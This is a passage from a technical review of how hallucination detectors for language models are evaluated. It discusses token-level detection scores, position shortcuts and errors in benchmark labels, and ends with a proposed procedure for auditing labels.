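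Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on faulty Math-500 solutions from 49% to 65%, higher than that of every model that supplied its training labels except o4-mini. The smallest version had nearly the same F1 as the 8-billion-parameter model but flagged about four times as many tokens in correct solutions.

TokenHD resembles Obeso's probes when they use adapters and run on another model's text, since both are then fine-tuned models judging words they didn't write. The bigger difference is the subject matter. A reader can find a mistake in algebra by working through it, but can't establish the page numbers of a journal article by reasoning alone. Good results in maths are therefore weak evidence that a text-only detector could find invented citations.

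*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested methods based on token probabilities. Its dataset, HalluEntity, divides 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, of which 15% are hallucinated. GPT-4o labelled the units using existing judgements of each biography's individual facts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels by hand. The table shows results with Llama-3-8B as the scoring model, and gives precision and recall at the threshold with the best F1.

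| Score | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token improbability | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Entropy has a precision of 17% against a base rate of 15%, so it is only slightly better than flagging at random. Focus is an adjusted score that combines improbability with entropy, carries over uncertainty from earlier tokens, and ignores words outside certain grammatical types. The last adjustment gives it an easy advantage on HalluEntity, which labels words such as "he" and "on" as not hallucinated. Yeh and colleagues found that Focus still gave high scores to many correct names.

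These results don't show how well ChatGPT's own entropy would have worked, because Llama was scoring another model's text. This may partly explain why entropy did worse here than in Obeso's LongFact test, where Llama-3.3-70B scored its own text. The choice among 17 scoring models made much less difference than the choice of score.

Mixture-of-experts models offer further internal signals. In these models, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) measured how undecided the router was, how far the chosen experts disagreed and how evenly the model used its experts. They combined these measures with standard ones in a classifier called InnerExpert, using labels from the language model GLM-5.1.

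On five sets of questions, the best version had an average token AUC of 0.76 with OLMoE, a small open model, and 0.75 with Gemma 4, compared with 0.64 and 0.54 for entropy. No single expert signal did well with both models. The token-level comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe on hidden states, so it is unclear whether the expert signals contain anything such a probe would miss.

### Position as a shortcut

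A detector can also succeed by learning where in a sentence errors usually occur. In HalluEntity, 9% of the first six words in a sentence are hallucinated, compared with 25% of the middle words and 36% of the last six. If the three groups were the same size, ranking words by group alone would give an AUC of about 0.67, higher than entropy achieved on the dataset.

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven detection methods on models that describe photographs. The baseline scores each object by how late it appears in the description. Averaged over six models, it had an AUC of 0.80. Only two of the seven methods did better, both based on attention and both with an AUC of 0.81.

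Those two methods depended heavily on an object's position in the text. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, moving it towards the start, the methods rated the same object as less likely to be hallucinated. Replacing those sentences with uninformative text kept the object in position and had little effect on the ratings. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-13B, one of the six models, to describe the smallest objects first, more errors came early and both methods performed close to chance.

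The study didn't include trained probes or text without images, so its results apply to the detectors above only by analogy. InnerExpert shows a hint of the same problem, though. One of its inputs is a running sum of the logarithms of attention weights. Those logarithms are almost never above zero, so the sum falls as an answer gets longer. On its own, this score had an average AUC of 0.31 with Gemma and 0.30 with OLMoE. Reversing it, so that lower sums count as more suspicious, would give 0.69 and 0.70, not far below the full classifier. Much of that performance could reflect a token's position in the answer, although the score also depends on the attention weights.

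Obeso and colleagues also report no baseline that uses position. Long answers often end with references, which are easy to invent, so position could contribute to their probes' AUC too. Researchers could measure its contribution by deleting the earlier paragraphs and scoring the same entities again.

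## What labelling errors do to a detector's score

In all the tests so far, any disagreement between a detector and the labels counted as the detector's mistake. Researchers who rechecked several well-known datasets found that the labels were often wrong instead. Correcting the labels can change which detector scores highest, but some correction methods favour certain detectors.

### The revision of RAGTruth

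In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the labels of 2,675 responses from RAGTruth's test set. A language model compared each response with its source and flagged 1,546 responses (58%) where its judgement differed from the original annotation. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed every flagged response independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The other 1,129 responses kept their original labels. Yu and colleagues checked a random sample of 70 of these and found more than 98% accurate.

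The revision added 3,540 hallucinated spans, and 676 responses in which the original annotators had marked nothing now have at least one. Yu and colleagues report that the number of hallucinated responses is 1.68 times the original count. The share of hallucinated responses must therefore have risen from a little over a third to about 60%, and about four in ten of the responses once labelled clean now count as hallucinated.

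The paper reports that the model flagged 1,546 responses and that the labels changed on 1,546 responses. If both figures are correct, the two reviewers changed the labels on every response the model flagged. That is possible, since adding a single span counts as a change, but it would be surprising in an independent review.

| Kind of added span | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | The source calls Turkey the easiest way into Syria, and the response calls it "a common route" |
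| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 900 | 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill, and the response has 100 passengers and 5 crew |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | The source says a fraternity would have to establish damages, and the response says it can't |
| Prior knowledge | 286 | "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 | |

The figure of 100 passengers is an error under any definition. Whether "common route" is an error depends on how loose a paraphrase is allowed to be. The revision therefore mixes corrected mistakes with a stricter standard, and the counts don't separate the two. RAGTruth's original annotators had agreed closely, but two people can agree because both missed the same error.

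Yu and colleagues score detectors only on the revised labels, so they don't show how much any score changed. LettuceDetect, the text classifier in Itkin's study, had a span F1 of 0.59 on the original labels and has 0.42 on the revised ones, with a precision of 73% and a recall of 29%. This comparison is rough, because the two tests may have used different versions of the detector or slightly different measures. One would expect recall to fall, because LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original labels and so learned to ignore whatever those annotators tended to ignore.

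The revised labels also make F1 for whole responses harder to interpret.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Vectara | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Flag every response (calculated) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Only Yu and colleagues' own detector, RT4CHART, scores higher than flagging everything. It splits a response into claims and has a language model check each one against the source. The label revision also began with a language model looking for unsupported content, so the new labels may favour detectors of this type.

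The best model to use inside RT4CHART differs between two revisions of the labels. The earlier revision, RAGTruth++, raised the number of marked spans in 408 responses from 86 to 865. On RAGTruth++, replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised RT4CHART's F1 from 0.78 to 0.89. On the newer labels, the same replacement lowered F1 from 0.85 to 0.80. RAGTruth++ leaves out the business descriptions, so the labels may not be the only cause of this difference.

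### Reopening only the disputed cases

Having a model choose which labels to review saves a lot of work, but any error the model shares with the original annotators stays in the data. The check of 70 unflagged responses gives only limited reassurance, because even with a single error in the sample, the true error rate could be as high as 8%, or nearly 90 of the 1,129 responses.

In discrepancy analysis, a similar procedure in medicine, researchers retest only the patients for whom a new test and an imperfect reference test disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that researchers usually advise against this procedure because its estimates are biased.

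A study by Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, shows the bias clearly. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations in two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). At least one model disagreed with the original label in 41 cases from QAGS-C and 242 from SummEval. Two authors reviewed all 41 QAGS-C cases and the first 100 from SummEval. The table shows how often they sided with a model against the original label.

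| Original label | Models that disagreed | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Both | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Hallucinated | Both | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Clean | One | 7 of 7 | 22 of 27 |
| Hallucinated | One | 0 of 13 | 1 of 10 |

When both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. The 34 unanimous decisions on SummEval are the most impressive, because the models had apparently found errors that three experts all missed. A SummEval summary counted as clean only if all three experts gave it full marks for consistency.

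However, the adjudicators could see the original label, each model's reason and the exact words it flagged. They accepted 72 of the 78 errors that a model flagged in summaries labelled "clean", but only 28 of the 63 verdicts that a summary labelled "hallucinated" had no errors. The models may have been better at finding errors than at ruling them out. Agreeing with a specific objection is also easier than searching a whole article for a reason to reject it. The adjudicators also used their own definitions of hallucination. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasons may have influenced the adjudicators.

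If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided the label. The five votes were the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so whenever the two models agreed, their label was chosen.

After the review, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. On SummEval the gains were 2.3 and 3.8 points, assuming the 142 unreviewed cases would have followed the same pattern as the 100 reviewed ones. But reviewing only disputed cases makes a gain likely whatever the adjudicators decide. Changing a label raises both models' accuracy if both disagreed with it. If only one did, the change raises that model's accuracy and lowers the other's by the same amount, so their average can't fall.

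If the adjudicators had decided each of the 41 QAGS-C cases by coin toss, GPT-5 Mini would have gained 5.3 points on average, more than it actually did. Gemini would have gained 3.6 points on average, well below its actual gain of 8.5, so Gemini's gain is better evidence that the original labels were wrong.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, also reopened only disputed cases, but their adjudicators saw neither the original labels nor the models' labels. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets, one of them the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. A group of four models disagreed with the original label in 182 of the 640 cases, and the adjudicators found the label wrong in 84 of those, or 46%, compared with 71% in Atasoy's study. Nahum and colleagues used weaker models, so hiding the labels may explain only part of the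 difference. The share of labels that were wrong ranged from 6% to 21% across the four datasets, which is enough to affect a comparison between detectors.

A disputed label may be wrong, correct or ambiguous. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking datasets, including RAGTruth. They reviewed the 344 statements for which a model had argued well against the label. The label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. For example, a document might give only a surname where the statement gives a full name.

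When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth among nine models. They sensibly excluded the four models that had flagged the cases from this ranking, but the ranking may still be biased. OpenAI's o1, which overtook MiniCheck, probably shares many judgements with two of the excluded models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, so removing cases that those two disputed would help o1 more than MiniCheck.

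### Auditing a model labeller

In these studies, a person made the final decision on any changed label. Obeso and colleagues used a model labeller, a language model that marks hallucinated text in place of a person, and checked its labels in three ways.

In the first check, a person searched the web for 50 of the labelled entities without seeing the labels, and agreed with the labelling model on 84% of them. With only 50 entities, the true agreement rate could be from about 71% to 92%. The check could not catch errors that the labelling model never marked, because all 50 entities came from that model's own list.

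The second check tested the labeller on planted errors. Obeso and colleagues had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversation and then insert subtle mistakes, such as a wrong date or a misattributed quotation. They recorded where each mistake was and ran the labeller on the resulting text. The labeller found 729 of the 904 planted errors (80.6%), but it also labelled 15.8% of the entities in unchanged text as hallucinated.

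If 10% of entities were hallucinated, about 59% of the labeller's "hallucinated" labels would be wrong, even if it caught every hallucination. A detector that correctly accepted the wrongly labelled entities would appear to have missed hallucinations.

Third, they relabelled 224 responses with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, instead of Claude Sonnet 4. Their probes' AUC rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.93 to 0.94 for Llama-3.3-70B.

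### The highest score a perfect detector could get

Obeso and colleagues note that labelling errors put a ceiling on performance. They don't calculate the ceiling, but it can be calculated from the two error rates if a labelling error depends only on whether the entity is truly hallucinated. An obscure name, for example, must be no more likely to get a wrong label than a famous one. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) makes the same assumption when it treats each noisy class as a mixture of the two true ones.

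Let t be the share of entities labelled hallucinated that really are, and m the share of entities labelled sound that are really hallucinated. AUC compares one entity from each group. A perfect detector scores the first one higher if it is truly hallucinated and the second is truly sound. It scores the second one higher if the reverse is true, and on average it gets half of the remaining pairs right. Adding these up gives

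highest possible AUC = ½ + (t − m)/2.

If 300 of 1,000 entities are hallucinated, a labeller with the audit's error rates marks 242 of the 300 and also 111 of the 700 sound ones. So t is 242/353, or 0.69, m is 58/647, or 0.09, and the highest possible AUC is 0.80. The middle column of the table gives the result for other base rates.

| True base rate | Both kinds of error | False flags only |
|---|---|---|
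| 5% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.93 |

With both kinds of error, the ceiling stays below 0.83 at every base rate, yet the probe with adapters on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.90 on LongFact. A real probe can't score higher than a perfect one, so some assumption in the calculation must not hold for this test.

One problem with using the 80.6% is that the labeller labelled 729 planted errors correctly and left the other 175 unlabelled, rather than labelling them sound. Since Obeso and colleagues score only labelled entities, a missed error is left out of the test instead of counting against the detector. The right-hand column, which includes only the false flags, is therefore closer to their test. In that column, an AUC of 0.90 is possible if about 40% of the scored entities are hallucinated, but only with a perfect probe,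 which is hard to believe.

The audit may also be unrepresentative. Each text had about nine planted errors, and a labeller that has found several mistakes in a passage may be more likely to flag the correct entities around them. In that case its false flag rate on ordinary answers would be lower than 15.8%, and the ceiling would be higher. But Obeso and colleagues point out that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than the claims in real answers, which would make the error rate on real answers higher.

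The remaining explanation is that the probe has learned to reproduce the labeller's mistakes. The labeller counts an entity as hallucinated if it can't find enough evidence, so it will tend to flag true but obscure names. A probe that responds to unfamiliar names will flag many of the same ones, and the test will count these shared mistakes as correct. The probe could then score above the ceiling, which assumes that labelling errors depend only on whether an entity is actually hallucinated.

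The probes' scores did not fall after relabelling with Opus, which is some evidence that the probes had not learned quirks peculiar to Sonnet. But the two labellers come from the same company and probably mislabel the same obscure entities, so the check can't rule out that the probes learned quirks the labellers share.

Shared errors also affect comparisons between detectors. If labelling errors depend only on the truth, they pull every detector's AUC towards 0.5 by the same factor, t − m, and the better detector still scores higher. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in a simulation that differences between two medical tests were strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference test's errors and the other's weren't. Obeso's probes were trained on Sonnet's labels and entropy wasn't, so the probes'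 lead over entropy may be somewhat exaggerated.

### Random errors and shared errors

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* tests the effect of different labelling errors. The answers in its dataset, TRIVIA+, are based on documents that are often very long. After two rounds of training, an annotator working alone was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

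When two TRIVIA+ annotators agreed, they were right only 89% of the time, which suggests that they tended to make the same mistakes, and adding a second annotator doesn't remove shared mistakes. If two people who are each right 77% of the time made independent mistakes on a yes-or-no question, they would be right 92% of the time when they agreed. The figure should be higher still for TRIVIA+, which has four possible labels for each sentence, because two people who are both wrong would often choose different labels.

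The researchers then replaced some of the test labels with worse ones and scored the same detectors again. The table gives F1 for two of them, a language model prompted with a few examples and a Mistral model fine-tuned on the original labels.

| Test labels | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from several annotators | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| From a language model | 0.93 | 0.71 |
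| Dissenting labels from selected annotators | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Dissenting labels chosen at random | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Random flips | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The language model's labels were only 74.9% accurate, but they raised the prompted detector's F1 from 0.69 to 0.93. The basic prompted detector in the same paper also had an accuracy of 74.9%, so the labeller and the detector are probably the same model with different prompts. Random label flips, however, lowered the scores because they affect easy cases as often as hard ones, and a detector that is right about an easy case is marked wrong if the label has been flipped.

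Human errors had less effect than random flips in three of the four comparisons in the table, probably because people make most of their mistakes on hard cases, where the detectors are already unreliable. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) describes the same pattern, in which items near the boundary between two classes are more likely to be mislabelled, and calls it a reasonable model of human annotation.

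In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, every kind of error in the training labels lowered the fine-tuned model's F1 from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64. Random flips gave a slightly lower score than the other kinds, and the discussion of the results reports no significant difference. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that errors which depend on the sample do significant harm, unlike random ones.

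The same paper shows that planted errors can inflate a detector's score. On HaluEval, where a model had been told to write wrong answers, a fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 99.6%. For errors that models made without being told to, the paper's text gives an F1 of 66% to 69%, although its table lists 67.1% for RAGTruth and 66.3% for TRIVIA+. AUC also fell, from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.87 on RAGTruth and 0.78 on TRIVIA+, so base rates can't explain the gap. Deliberately wrong answers seem to differ from natural ones in ways that a detector can easily learn.

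This is also a reason to be cautious about Obeso's audit. If planted errors are easier for a labeller to spot too, Claude probably finds fewer than 80.6% of the errors models make on their own.

### How to audit a set of labels

These studies suggest a procedure for auditing labels without favouring any detector. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Draw a random sample from both groups.** Suppose a dataset has 10,000 entities, of which 1,000 are labelled hallucinated. The auditors draw 200 from those and 200 from the other 9,000. If the labeller also chose which entities to list, as Claude did for Obeso and colleagues, they should read some complete passages too, to find errors that it never listed.

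2. **Relabel it blind.** Reviewers should see the text and the evidence, but no earlier label, detector score or model's reason. The annotators in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two datasets of sentences paired with logical formulas, worked without seeing the output of the models under test. At least two people should review each item, and preferably none of them should have built a detector that the labels will be used to rank.

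3. **Separate wrong labels from ambiguous ones.** A date that contradicts the source is an error. The "common route" through Turkey is a matter of interpretation, and forcing a yes or no hides that.

4. **Estimate both error rates.** Suppose 160 of the 200 "hallucinated" entities really are hallucinated, and so are 10 of the 200 "sound" ones. Scaled up to the full dataset, that is 800 correct flags and 450 missed hallucinations. The labeller's recall is then 800/1,250, or 64%, and it wrongly flags 200 of 8,750 sound entities, or 2.3%. A 5% error rate among "sound" labels looks harmless, but here it means that the labeller misses more than a third of all hallucinations. The estimate is also imprecise. With 10 errors in a sample of 200, the number missed could be anywhere from about 250 to 800, so this group often needs the larger sample.

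5. **Calculate the ceiling and check for shared errors.** In this example t is 0.80 and m is 0.05, so the highest possible AUC is 0.875 if the errors depend only on the truth. To test that assumption, the auditors can compare the detector's scores on the 40 sound entities that the labeller wrongly flagged with its scores on other sound entities. If the first group scores much higher, the detector shares the labeller's mistakes and its published score is too high.

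6. **Rescore every detector on the relabelled sample.** This includes the items where the detectors and the old labels agreed. Each item has to be weighted by the size of its group, because the sample contains far more "hallucinated" labels than the full dataset.

7. **Report the scores under each reading of the label.** One score can count ambiguous items as hallucinated, another can count them as sound, and a third can leave them out. Where the evidence allows, unsupported and non-factual text should have separate scores as well, since the choice of target changed the precision of Cao and colleagues' rejection class considerably.
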